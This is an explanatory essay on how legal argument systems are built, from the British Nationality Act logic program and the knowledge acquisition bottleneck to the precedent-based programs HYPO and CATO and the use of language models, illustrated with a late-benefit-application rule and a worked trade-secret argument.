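# Hand-built knowledge and machine learning in legal argument systems

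## What a legal argument system needs to know

A legal argument system is a computer program that produces or assesses reasons for and against a legal conclusion, for instance that a taxpayer owes a penalty or that a former employee stole a trade secret. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law build such programs partly to understand legal reasoning, and partly in the hope that lawyers, officials and judges can use them to test their own thinking. Every such program needs legal knowledge. People who know the law can write it down in a form that a computer can apply, or the program can learn it from texts and decided cases. Writing it down has always been difficult because it takes so much work.

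How much work it takes to build a legal argument system depends on what goes into a legal argument, and a small example can show most of what is involved. Suppose a law makes a late application for benefits inadmissible unless the applicant has a reasonable excuse for the delay. The agency turns an inadmissible application away without asking whether the applicant qualifies. The Utrecht computer scientist Henry Prakken discusses this rule in *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?* (2024), taking it from Van Eck's 2018 doctoral thesis on automated government decisions in the Netherlands. Now suppose a parent applies nine days late because her child was ill.

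### What goes into a legal argument

The simplest part is applying a rule to facts, which lawyers call the legal syllogism. If the rule's conditions hold, its consequence follows. For example, if late applications are inadmissible unless the applicant has a reasonable excuse, then an application filed late without such an excuse is inadmissible. The conclusion of one step can serve as a condition in the next, and computers handle long chains of these steps quickly and without mistakes.

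It is still unclear whether the parent had a reasonable excuse. Legislators write in general terms because a rule has to cover situations that they cannot list in advance. As a result, legal terms have open texture, meaning that they leave unsettled which cases they cover. "Reasonable excuse" surely covers an applicant who lay unconscious in hospital and excludes one who could not be bothered. The parent's case is somewhere in between, and applying logic to the words alone cannot decide it.

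Dutch administrative law has a real counterpart, though it concerns objections and appeals against official decisions rather than first applications. As the law firm VBK's *Conclusie AG Widdershoven* (2023) explains, article 6:7 of the General Administrative Law Act sets a six-week limit, and article 6:11 excuses a late filer who cannot reasonably be held to have been in default. A chart by another firm, Stibbe (2024), lists factors that bear on that judgment, including the length of the delay, the filer's expertise, whether the filer is a citizen, a business or a public body, and whether other parties have interests at stake.

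Stibbe's chart also shows that exceptions can have exceptions of their own. A late filing is inadmissible unless the delay is excusable. A mistake by the filer's adviser is normally at the filer's own risk and does not excuse the delay, unless the adviser faced special personal circumstances, and the standard is stricter for professional advisers than for ordinary citizens. This kind of reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion that followed from the rule. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that a conflicting rule of higher rank can also override a rule that applies on its face.

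When the wording of a rule doesn't settle a case, lawyers compare the case with earlier ones. Similar cases should be treated alike, and in common-law countries such as England and the United States a court must follow earlier decisions by courts of sufficient rank. Courts in continental Europe rely more on written codes, and scholars there condense important decisions into general interpretive rules, but comparing cases still matters when a term is vague. Suppose a judge once excused an applicant who had been ill himself. The parent will argue that her case is similar. The agency will answer that the earlier applicant was too sick to fill in a form and she was not. Lawyers call this a distinction, a difference between the precedent and the new case that gives a reason not to follow the precedent.

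Both statements are true, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Prakken notes that lawyers then turn to the interests and values behind the rule. They might ask, for example, whether the applicant's health or family life outweighs the agency's interest in processing applications efficiently. Each side picks the facts, rules and precedents that favour it and tries to deal with those that don't. A program that could only reach conclusions, and couldn't set out the best case for the losing side, would miss a large part of what lawyers do.

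### Three ways to build the system

In a knowledge-based system, people write the legal rules, concepts or case descriptions down explicitly, and the program applies them by a known procedure. The designers in Van Eck's example did this in the most direct way possible. They decided that an applicant no more than seven days late had a reasonable excuse and that anybody later than that had none. In outline:

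```
inadmissible       IF  days_late > 0  AND NOT  reasonable_excuse
reasonable_excuse  IF  days_late <= 7
```

Only an applicant who satisfies the second line is excused. The parent is nine days late, which is over the seven-day limit, so her application is inadmissible. Her child's illness doesn't affect the result because the program has no way to represent it. An applicant who simply forgot and applied five days late is excused.

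The seven-day rule has some advantages, since agencies process such applications in bulk, the dates are already in the file, and everybody gets the same treatment. Van Eck found that the automated systems in two case studies handled unusual cases badly, and Prakken suspects this reflects a deliberate political choice to put standardisation and legal certainty above justice in the individual case. He objects to the seven-day rule because a judge ultimately decides what counts as a reasonable excuse, and judges often look at the circumstances. The program also cannot give reasons for departing from its own rule, so an official who thinks the parent deserves better can only ignore its advice.

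Knowledge-based systems can be less crude than this. One kind, the case-based system, stores precedents that people have described in terms of factors, which are recurring patterns of facts that favour one side. Given the earlier decision about the applicant who was ill, such a program could argue for the parent that illness got in the way of applying in both cases. It could then distinguish the cases on the agency's behalf and reply for the parent, for example that nursing a sick child interferes with paperwork as much as being sick does. (Researchers call a related exchange, in which one side cites a precedent, the other answers it and the first rebuts the answer, a three-ply argument.) The program produces competing arguments, but it can pick a winner only if its designers have also given it a way to rank the interests involved. It can match the two cases only because somebody recorded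 both illnesses under a common heading.

A data-driven system learns its behaviour from examples or texts instead of being given explicit rules. For example, a program could learn from thousands of old benefit decisions which features of an application went with acceptance. The data-driven systems that now attract most attention are language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and a procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the network a great deal of information that nobody entered by hand. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.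 The model answers a question by producing one word or fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Prakken illustrates the effect with the Dutch footballer Johan Cruijff. A model will complete "Johan Cruijff was born in" with "Amsterdam" because those words so often occur together, and in his view it only seems to know the fact. This arguably settles little, because how a system learned is a separate question from how well it argues, which only tests can answer. The method does mean that the model's legal knowledge is not written down anywhere, and that its answers cannot reliably be traced to the texts behind them.

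Given the late-application rule and the parent's letter, a language model would immediately write a readable opinion, without anyone having to define "excuse" or list factors. It would very probably treat the child's illness as relevant, and it would argue the agency's side as well if asked. But an official could not look up which reading of "reasonable excuse" the model applied, or be sure that the next parent with the same story would get the same answer. In 2024 Prakken asked ChatGPT six times who had supervised his doctorate and got different names each time, all of them wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows what an official would want to rule out. The official also could not tell from a language model's opinion, however well written, whether it was faithful, meaning that the stated reasons were the ones that produced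 the answer. With the seven-day program, an official can check this by reading two lines.

A hybrid system combines explicit legal knowledge with a learned model. In the benefits office, a language model could extract "nine days late" and "child ill" from the parent's letter, explicit rules or precedents could supply the arguments, and the language model could then write the result in ordinary prose. Prakken favours roughly this division of labour, but somebody still has to write the explicit legal knowledge.

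### Where the bottleneck idea comes from

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the labour of eliciting, encoding, checking and updating expert knowledge, which limits how far knowledge-based systems can grow. The idea is older than most work on law and computers, and comes from research on expert systems, programs meant to match specialists in a narrow field by using their knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University is usually credited with the phrase. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces him as "the father of expert systems".

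Feigenbaum worked on DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first expert system and concludes from it that expert performance depends on extensive, explicit knowledge of a particular field as well as on general methods of inference. If that is right, a better inference method will not make up for missing knowledge, and progress depends on how fast people can get knowledge out of experts and into the machine. In his 1977 conference paper *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum called the person who does this work a "knowledge engineer" and listed acquiring, representing and using knowledge as separate technical issues. Researchers soon wanted to avoid this labour, and a companion project, Meta-DENDRAL, learned some of the chemical rules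 from examples.

Writers on law have since used the term "bottleneck" for two different problems. Santosh and colleagues stress that knowledge-based systems take a great deal of expertise and modelling effort. Prakken also includes knowledge that is hard to write down at all, such as common sense, empathy or a feel for what is fair. More money would help with the first problem, but it is much less clear that it would help with the second. The difference matters for any claim that language models have removed the bottleneck, and such claims are easier to test if one splits the work into smaller tasks.

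### Six tasks

1. Finding the relevant knowledge. For the late application this means the statute, any regulations under it, the court decisions on excuses and whatever policy the agency follows. It also includes things that no legal source bothers to state, such as that a parent cannot leave a feverish toddler alone to go and post a form.

2. Choosing between interpretations. "Reasonable excuse" could mean a short delay, a delay outside the applicant's control, or a delay that looks forgivable once one has weighed everything. Reading more sources may narrow the choice without settling it, and the person at the keyboard may have no authority to settle it.

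3. Encoding the knowledge. Somebody has to turn the chosen reading into rules, factors or priorities that a computer can execute. For legal texts this step goes by the name of formalisation. Once it is done, a solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal rules by fixed logical steps, can take over. The seven-day rule takes one line. A faithful version of Stibbe's chart, with its exceptions to exceptions and its matters of degree, would take a good many, and some of its entries say what to consider without saying how much it counts.

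4. Describing the facts of each case in the system's terms. The parent writes that her son "had a bad week". Does that fall under illness, and did it prevent her from applying? In a system that uses factors this is factor labelling, deciding which factors are present in the text of a particular case. Experts can write a rule once, but this task comes back with every application, and with every precedent that goes into the collection.

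5. Updating the knowledge. In early 2024 one of the highest Dutch administrative courts set a new course on late objections and appeals. According to VBK's *Verschoonbare termijnoverschrijding* (2024), the ruling relaxed the strict approach that judges had taken until then, though on some points it went less far than the court's adviser, the advocate general, had proposed. A program that faithfully encoded the old approach would have gone on applying it until somebody noticed.

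6. Checking the knowledge. Experts need to confirm that the rules match the law and that the program gives acceptable answers in real cases. Prakken counts it as an advantage of well-designed knowledge-based systems that experts can inspect what is in them, whereas with a language model they mostly have to test the output. Either way they need a standard to check against, and experts do not always supply one. Santosh and colleagues cite work on European human rights cases in which even two legal experts did not agree well on which words of a text mattered to the outcome.

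Doing one of these tasks well may not improve the others. The seven-day program has no encoding errors, but it is still a doubtful account of the law because its designers went wrong in choosing an interpretation. Even if a language model read every letter perfectly and passed the facts to that program, the parent's application would still be rejected.

Choices made in one task can also create work in another. The designers made everything depend on the date, so describing each case took only a subtraction. An interpretation that respects the circumstances is better law, but it requires somebody to read every letter. Updating the system can mean redoing earlier work. If a court decides that the applicant's expertise matters, and nobody recorded expertise in the old precedents, somebody has to go back and describe them again. Faster encoding also creates more work for reviewers. If a language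 model drafts a thousand rules in an afternoon, the lawyers who used to write rules have to check them all, and a plausible mistake may be harder to spot in someone else's rule than in one's own.

Prakken writes that the data-driven approach avoids the bottleneck because the computer learns the knowledge itself. This is fair for encoding but too generous for the labour as a whole. He concedes in a note that some relevant knowledge, including common sense, cannot be learned automatically from data because people leave it unsaid. Learned systems are also hard to update. Santosh and colleagues observe that on the day a court changes the law, there are masses of training examples for the old rule and hardly any for the new one. If the agency replaced its seven-day program with a language model, it would no longer have a line of code to correct, but it would still have to check whether the model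 followed the new ruling.

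## Statutes written as rules, 1970–1995

The idea of having computers construct legal arguments goes back at least to 1970, when Buchanan, a computer scientist from the DENDRAL project, and Headrick, a lawyer, published a proposal, *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Law Review. They complained that lawyers saw the computer as a storehouse for cases, while computer scientists saw law as a collection of correct answers. The search systems of the time could find every document that contained a chosen word, but a lawyer still had to read the documents and work out an argument. Buchanan and Headrick wanted a program that would help with that work.

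Buchanan and Headrick's main example was an old contract case, Boston Ice Co. v. Potter. A customer had left Boston Ice for a rival. Boston Ice then bought the rival, resumed deliveries without telling him, and sued when he discovered who his supplier was and refused to pay. The company's lawyer might argue that delivering the ice was an offer and using it an acceptance, or that the rival's contract had passed to Boston Ice. The second argument makes new facts relevant, such as whether the customer had originally left because of poor service. Buchanan and Headrick divided the lawyer's work into finding a chain of rules from the facts to the desired result, recognising which facts matter, choosing between conflicting rules, and finding analogies. DENDRAL, which generated candidate molecules and tested them against the data, offered a model for the first task, since a program might generate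 and test arguments in the same way. They knew of no program that could recognise and reinterpret factual statements.

They also expected trouble in getting the rules from lawyers, because they thought lawyers apply complicated rules without being much aware of them. They worried about who would control such a program, since battles over legislation might move from the legislature to "the offices of programmers". The designers who turned "reasonable excuse" into seven days had this kind of control on a small scale.

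Large-scale funding arrived in the 1980s with Britain's Alvey programme, a government scheme for advanced computing research. The programme spent £200 million of public funds and drew almost as much from industry, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith 2010). Philip Leith, an early critic of the field, recalls that funders thought there were two easy ways to build a legal expert system. Developers could take some experts away for a few days and have them lay out the rules, or they could translate legislation directly into a formal language. The second way seemed to avoid the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since Parliament had already written the rules down.

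### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), from Imperial College London, is the best-known attempt. It translated most of a 1981 statute on citizenship into an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The researchers chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, still too new for court decisions to have complicated it.

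Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, on 1 January 1983, if at the time of the birth either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country. In simplified notation, the rules needed for this are:

```
acquires(X, D, s1.1)     IF  born_in_UK(X)  AND  born_on(X, D)
                         AND  D is 1 January 1983 or later
                         AND  qualifying_parent(X, D)

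qualifying_parent(X, D)  IF  parent(P, X)  AND  citizen(P, D)
qualifying_parent(X, D)  IF  parent(P, X)  AND  settled_in_UK(P, D)

citizen(X, T)            IF  alive(X, T)  AND  acquires(X, D, S)
                         AND  D is no later than T
                         AND NOT  lost_citizenship(X, between D and T)
```

The capital letters are variables. X and P stand for people, D and T for dates, and S for whichever section of the Act confers citizenship.

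Prolog applies such rules by backward chaining, starting from the conclusion and looking for facts that would establish it. Suppose a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The last rule could establish this, so the program checks its conditions in turn. Peter has to be alive and to have acquired citizenship by that date. Section 1(1) provides one way to acquire it, so the program prompts the user for Peter's place and date of birth. He was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, which is late enough to meet the section's date requirement.

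The remaining condition concerns Peter's parents. The user names William as Peter's father, so the program must establish that William was a citizen on the day Peter was born. It applies the same citizenship rule to William. He was born in 1952, so section 1(1) does not apply to him, but section 11(1) made citizens of people who, just before the Act took effect, were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in Britain. The user confirms that William met both conditions, and the program concludes that he was a citizen. Once the user confirms that Peter never renounced his citizenship or had it taken away, the program concludes that Peter is a citizen too. At any point the user can type "why" to see which rule prompted a question, or "how" to see the steps behind an answer.

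### Exceptions, negation and people who might have been citizens

Section 11(2) contains an exception to section 11(1). Sergot and colleagues handled it by adding to the rule for 11(1) the condition that section 11(2) does not bar the person. Prolog treats "not barred" as true when every attempt to prove "barred" has failed, a method called negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions, because people normally assume that an exception doesn't apply until someone shows that it does. But it is safe only if the program contains everything relevant. If another statute also conferred citizenship, failing to find a route to it in this Act would not show that a person was a foreigner.

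Abandoned babies caused more difficulty. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The baby is therefore a citizen if nobody can show that its parents did not qualify, which involves two negations. Suppose the program treats both as failure to prove. When the parents are unknown, it cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. That conclusion counts as "the contrary", so the program denies citizenship to exactly the babies whom section 1(2) protects. The inner "not" has to mean that somebody has established that the parents did not qualify.

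Sergot and colleagues could have repaired this by writing explicit rules for not being a citizen and not being settled, but they gave up on that approach because the Act contains too many separate possibilities. Instead, they had the program prompt the user for the answer, and only after the user had identified both parents. They also found an apparent gap in the law. If the parents are identified years later and turn out not to have qualified, the child's citizenship ought to lapse, but the Act does not provide for this.

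Counterfactual conditions were the most laborious to encode. Some provisions of the Act depend on whether a person, often a dead parent, would have become a citizen "but for his having died". Prolog has no direct way to express this, so for each such phrase the team worked out which conditions the drafters had in mind and wrote a parallel set of rules for people who had died before the relevant date. They called the work extremely tedious and pointed out that the drafters had used the phrase to avoid writing out all those conditions.

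### How much work it took

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in July and August 1983, without help from a legal expert. The team spent most of October and November working to fit the rules on the small computers of the day, and by December about 150 of them ran on a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory.

This was remarkably little labour, and Sergot and colleagues concluded from it that formalising legislation almost entirely avoids the problem of getting knowledge out of experts, because the law is already written down. They quoted Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, which called that problem "the critical bottleneck". They were largely right about finding and encoding the rules of this Act. But the two months did not include a systematic check by lawyers, and the team tried the program on only a limited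 number of real and invented people. They never meant to build a working service.

Writing the program also meant interpreting the Act. For example, the program makes an abandoned baby a citizen from the day it is found, although the Act arguably points to the day of birth. The dates differ by a few days at most and the rule is easy to change, but choosing between them was a legal decision. Where the Act uses vague terms, including "good character" and "reasonable excuse", the program assumes that they apply and qualifies its answer, so that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This discloses the assumption but leaves the user with the question on which a lawyer's advice would be most useful.

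The Nationality Act was also a favourable choice because it raises questions that most people can answer. Bench-Capon (2012), in *What Makes a System a Legal Expert?*, attributes the program's success to these questions, since almost everybody knows when and where they were born. He finds its imitators much less convincing. To show why, he wrote four rules in the same style for American trade secrets law. A user running them soon has to say whether the two parties had a confidential relationship, which nobody can answer without knowing a good range of earlier decisions.

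Researchers then ran a larger trial on the British law of supplementary benefit, a payment for people on low incomes. Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues report in *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers* that the legislation ran to 600 pages and that the researchers encoded 90 per cent of it in two months, though nobody evaluated the result. They managed this partly by breaking up the statutory language as little as possible. One rule exempts people from having to be available for work if they are "regularly and substantially engaged in caring for" a severely disabled person. The program keeps that phrase almost whole, so the official using it still has to decide how much care is substantial.

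### Two attempts to add expertise

Anne Gardner, a computer scientist and lawyer, addressed the problem of vague terms with a program about offer and acceptance in contract law, which she described in a 1987 book. Arcidiacono explains in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, a review with the same title as the book, that the program first tried to match a rule's conditions directly to the facts. If that failed, it could use the facts of past cases as examples for or against applying the rule, then continue the deduction. Gardner used this method to separate easy questions from hard ones. A question was easy if the available rules and examples all supported one answer. If they conflicted, the question was hard, and the program was meant to leave it to a human.

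Sorting hard questions from easy ones is a better response to open texture than assuming that every vague term applies, because it shows the lawyer where to spend time. But the sorting depends on what the builder has put into the program. If the builder had missed the one decision that went the other way, the program would have classed a hard question as easy.

The Latent Damage System of 1988 made more use of a practitioner's knowledge. Latent damage is damage that nobody could reasonably have discovered when it occurred, such as a defect in a building's foundations. The law has to set how long the victim has to sue. Richard Susskind, who had studied expert systems through legal theory, built the program with Phillip Capper, an established lawyer who had also worked as a programmer. It was one of the few systems of the decade that the public could obtain. Leith notes that it covered six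 pages of dense legislation and was meant for expert users.

The expert and the specialist builder covered only six pages together, and neither Leith's history nor Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, gives the number of hours they took. Susskind listed eleven parts of the work in which he thought legal theory had helped, including choosing the software, drawing academic knowledge out of the expert and interpreting the legislation. Bench-Capon objects that nobody had built the same system without the theory, so there was nothing to compare it with.

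### Keeping the program in step with the statute

A program that implements a statute has to change when the statute does. The usual way to make this easier was isomorphism, which means making the encoded rules mirror the structure of the legal text. Each section gets its own rule or small group of rules, and an exception in a separate subsection stays separate in the program. If Parliament amends section 11(2), a programmer can go straight to the rule with that label, and a lawyer can check the two texts side by side. In a decision tree that merges all the sections to reach answers quickly, one amendment might affect branches throughout the tree.

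The word entered the field in a 1989 paper by Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who had earlier worked for Britain's Department of Health and Social Security. Sergot and colleagues had already argued for staying close to the text because it makes a program easier to maintain. That benefit is limited in their own program, where the parallel rules for dead parents correspond to no separate text in the Act, so a change to the ordinary rule has to be repeated in the copy.

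A definition can force changes to many rules. Under section 50 a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate if its parents later marry. Whether a man counts as a parent can therefore depend on the date, and when the team noticed this, it had to revise every rule with a parent in its conditions. Sergot and colleagues wrote that with hundreds of rules in place, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

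Mirroring the text also leaves the encoder with choices. In 2009 Bench-Capon and Thomas Gordon published four encodings of a fragment of German family law, three of them isomorphic. Choosing among them depended on other considerations, such as which side has to prove what.

### The objections of Leith and Moles

Leith attacked the Imperial College work in a 1986 paper, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He argued that the meaning of a law comes out of argument between opponents, each of whom reads the facts and the text to suit a client, so a program that stores one reading settles the argument before it starts. He imagined two users of expert systems in court, each waving a printout that predicted victory.

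He supports this with interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. The barristers valued knowing procedure more than knowing the substance of the law, and one thought that almost every case depended on the judge. The interviews are good evidence that statutory rules are a small part of a barrister's expertise, but weaker evidence about claims that never reach a barrister, which include most claims for benefits.

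The legal theorist Robert Moles objected that law does not consist of rules. He argued that judges consider the consequences when they decide cases, and that people who believe rules apply "in an all or nothing fashion" are taking law in a dangerous direction.

Bench-Capon replied in 1994, drawing on his time at the department. Officials there knew that they could not foresee every case, so they combined rigid conditions with deliberately loose ones. One benefit went to married women who were too ill for paid work and for "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". The looseness was intentional, but adjudicators applied the words very differently. A tribunal then interpreted them more generously than the policy makers had intended, and the government had the legislation amended. Deduction and judgment both had a place in this law, and a rule can represent the combination:

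```
award_benefit(C)  IF  age(C) > 65  AND  resident_in_UK(C)
                  AND  seems_deserving(Judge, C)
```

The last condition can be true only if the judge thinks so. Bench-Capon suggests reading all the conditions this way, since a determined judge might even treat a sick claimant of 55 as if he were 65. A rule in a program then only permits a conclusion, and the user can reject any step. If a builder adds a rule of thumb from past cases, such as that judges have always found widows deserving, the program should label it as a generalisation and show the cases it came from.

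This answers Moles on the narrow point that writing law as rules does not commit anyone to mechanical judging. Bench-Capon concedes that the criticism may be fair against the original Nationality Act program. The program he defends avoids fixing a contestable interpretation by handing the question back to the user, but this saves no work on that question and requires a user sophisticated enough to notice that there is a decision to make. An official who gets definite answers from a screen all day may well stop noticing these decisions.

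### Why benefits and tax offices used them anyway

Bench-Capon and colleagues describe translating legislation into executable rules as a notable commercial success. The company Softlaw took up the approach, kept the links between rules and source text, and added a restricted form of English for writing the rules. After several changes of ownership, the product went to Oracle, which by 2012 was selling it to governments around the world. In 2010, Leith judged that legal expert systems had never really worked, and that critical analysis of any supposed success would show that people did not use it. That judgment is too sweeping, but he had good examples. A sentencing program for magistrates never got past the demonstration stage, and Leith doubts that magistrates wanted a computer to structure their decisions.

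Research and practice had already split by 1989, when Bench-Capon observed in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* that researchers insisted on rich models of legal concepts and obligations while developers were building much simpler systems and reporting that they worked. He attributed this to the two groups having different decision-makers in mind. A senior judge facing an unclear law needs more than rules, while an official who processes routine claims mostly needs to apply a complicated set of provisions correctly.

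Prakken gives similar reasons. Benefits and tax officials can verify most facts from files or government databases, and few of their cases call for sophisticated legal argument. The difficulty lies in the number of regulations, how their conditions combine, and calculating amounts and time limits. Civil servants were bad at this. Prakken cites Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s, reported by Svensson in 2002, in which more than half of the decisions on social assistance applications had at least one legal defect. That left plenty of room for improvement, but the figure does not measure how much the programs improved decisions. Prakken's evidence of improvement is later work by Van Eck and colleagues, who found that simple rule-based systems can make government decisions considerably better and more efficient.

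In her 2018 thesis, however, van Eck found that two such systems had trouble with non-standard cases, and that it was hard to explain how they worked in general or why they had produced a particular decision. Prakken finds this surprising in systems built from explicit rules. He suspects poor design and says the question needs more research. The Nationality Act program could display the rule behind every step in 1983 because its builders had chosen software that could do this. To provide such explanations, an agency has to make the same choice and then let officials and applicants see them.

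## Precedents described by factors, 1984–2019

Bench-Capon's trade-secret rules could not determine whether the parties had a confidential relationship. In American common law, that question depends largely on earlier decisions. A judge decides one dispute on its own facts, and lawyers in later cases argue about which of those facts mattered.

Cases that count as similar in law may look nothing alike. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of decisions in which courts compared a scaffold, a lift, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water with a car. All of them were dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that compared the objects would miss this similarity, so a person has to specify what it should compare.

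Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN project, which began in the 1970s, tried to represent such arguments in depth. Its best-known subject is *Eisner v. Macomber*, a 1920 tax case about a shareholder who received extra shares in proportion to those she already had. The majority of the Supreme Court held that the new shares were not income, since she owned the same fraction of the company as before. The dissenters compared them with a cash dividend, which was taxable. McCarty modelled the theories of both sides. As Santosh and colleagues recount, he came to see a hard case as a contest between theories of the disputed rules, in which each lawyer builds a theory that gives the desired result and tries to persuade the court to prefer it. This account of legal argument is convincing, but reproducing the arguments in a single case took a detailed model of shares, dividends and ownership.

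### HYPO's dimensions

HYPO described many more cases in much less depth. Kevin Ashley built it in the 1980s as a doctoral student of Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It generated arguments about trade secret disputes, in which the plaintiff typically accuses a competitor or former employee of taking valuable information the plaintiff had tried to keep secret.

Ashley described each case by its dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case, each ranging from the best position for the plaintiff to the best position for the defendant. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret. Another is the plaintiff's security measures, ranked at eight levels from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. HYPO had thirteen dimensions, though according to Bench-Capon only three of them had more than two positions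 in practice. The others recorded facts such as whether the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

HYPO had 33 precedents. Given a new case, it worked out which dimensions each precedent shared with that case. One precedent was more "on point" than another if it shared all the dimensions that the other shared with the new case, plus at least one more. In a dispute about rivets, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two, but HYPO did not rank the first higher because its three did not include the other's two. This method did not require anyone to assign weights to the dimensions, but it left many precedents tied.

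Bench-Capon gives two reasons why a statistical method for separating plaintiffs' wins from defendants' wins would not have suited HYPO. Lawyers do not reason that way, and the method would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases, each analysed by hand.

Rissland and David Skalak later extended the approach to statutes in CABARET, a program that dealt with the American tax deduction for a home office. The program represented the statute as rules and used precedents to help interpret its unclear terms. The rules also made case comparisons more sensible, because differences unrelated to the disputed term no longer counted.

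### CATO's factors and hierarchy

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989. There he and Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue with precedents. CATO replaced dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent and always favour the same side. It had 26 of them, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. The table shortens the definitions given by Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*

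| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
| --- | --- |
| F2 Bribe-employee: defendant paid plaintiff's employee to defect with information | F1 Disclosure-in-negotiations: plaintiff told defendant the secret while negotiating |
| F4 Agreed-not-to-disclose: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3 Employee-sole-developer: defendant's employee had developed the product alone |
| F6 Security-measures: plaintiff took steps to protect the secret | F5 Agreement-not-specific: the agreement left unclear what was confidential |
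| F7 Brought-tools: plaintiff's former employee brought development materials along | F10 Secrets-disclosed-outsiders: plaintiff told outsiders |
| F8 Competitive-advantage: the information saved defendant time or money | F11 Vertical-knowledge: the information concerns customers and suppliers |
| F12 Outsider-disclosures-restricted: the outsiders had to keep the secret | F16 Info-reverse-engineerable: others could work out the secret from the product |
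| F13 Non-competition-agreement: the parties had one | F17 Info-independently-generated: defendant did its own research |
| F14 Restricted-materials-used: defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions | F19 No-security-measures: plaintiff took none |
| F15 Unique-product: only plaintiff made the product | F20 Info-known-to-competitors: competitors knew the secret |
| F18 Identical-products: the two products were the same | F23 Waiver-of-confidentiality: plaintiff gave up confidentiality by agreement |
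| F21 Knew-info-confidential: defendant knew it was confidential | F24 Info-obtainable-elsewhere: public sources contained the information |
| F22 Invasive-techniques: defendant used them to get the information | F25 Info-reverse-engineered: defendant did work it out from the product |
| F26 Deception: defendant got the information by deceit | F27 Disclosure-in-public-forum: plaintiff revealed it in public |

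Describing a case now meant going through a checklist, and CATO's collection grew to 148 cases. But the descriptions lost detail. Factor F16, for example, applies to a product that a competitor could copy after a quick look, and may also apply to one that would take experts years to copy. HYPO's dimensions let lawyers argue about where a case fell on a range, but with factors, the person who describes the case decides this before the program starts.

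Aleven also arranged the factors in a hierarchy. Above the 26 factors are more abstract ones, and at the top are five issues: whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff tried to keep it secret, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, whether the defendant used improper means, and whether the defendant used the information. A link in the hierarchy means that the lower factor is a reason for or against the higher one. A small part of it looks like this:

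```
confidential relationship
    notice of confidentiality    for: F4, F13, F14, F21   against: F5, F23
    confidentiality agreement    for: F4                  against: F23

information known or available
    available elsewhere          for: F16, F24
```

### A worked argument

Suppose a sauce maker sues a distributor for copying its recipe. The sauce maker kept the recipe in a safe (F6), and the distributor knew that it was confidential (F21). However, a competent chemist could work out the recipe from a bottle of the sauce (F16). There are three precedents, all invented for this example:

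| Case | Winner | Factors | Shared with the recipe case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | plaintiff | F4, F6, F21 | F6, F21 |
| Birch | plaintiff | F14, F16 | F16 |
| Cedar | defendant | F6, F16, F20 | F6, F16 |

The sauce maker needs a precedent that a plaintiff won. Birch is a poor choice because the defendant won Cedar, which shares with the recipe case every factor that Birch does, and more. Alder shares two factors with the recipe case, and no precedent that a defendant won shares both of them plus another. The sauce maker therefore cites Alder and argues that a plaintiff who protects its information should win against a defendant who knew it was confidential.

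The distributor answers by distinguishing Alder. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define a distinction formally. Let N be the set of factors in the new case and P the set of factors in the precedent. A factor *f* is a distinction if it meets either of these conditions:

- *f* ∈ P, *f* ∉ N, and *f* favours the side that won the precedent;
- *f* ∈ N, *f* ∉ P, and *f* favours the side that lost the precedent.

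In both situations, the side that won the precedent had a stronger case than the same side has now. A difference that makes the new case stronger for that side is not a distinction, and CATO was meant to teach students to leave such differences out.

The distributor distinguishes Alder on two grounds. The defendant in Alder had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), and the distributor has not. The recipe can also be worked out from the product (F16), and nobody showed that the information in Alder could be. The distributor then cites Cedar as a counterexample, since the plaintiff in Cedar also took security measures but lost in a case where the information could be reverse-engineered.

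The sauce maker can rebut this by distinguishing Cedar, where competitors already knew the secret (F20) and there was no evidence that the defendant knew it was confidential (F21). The sauce maker can also cite Birch, where the plaintiff won despite F16, to show that F16 does not necessarily defeat a claim. This completes the three-ply argument. The distributor could still point out that the defendant in Birch used restricted materials (F14).

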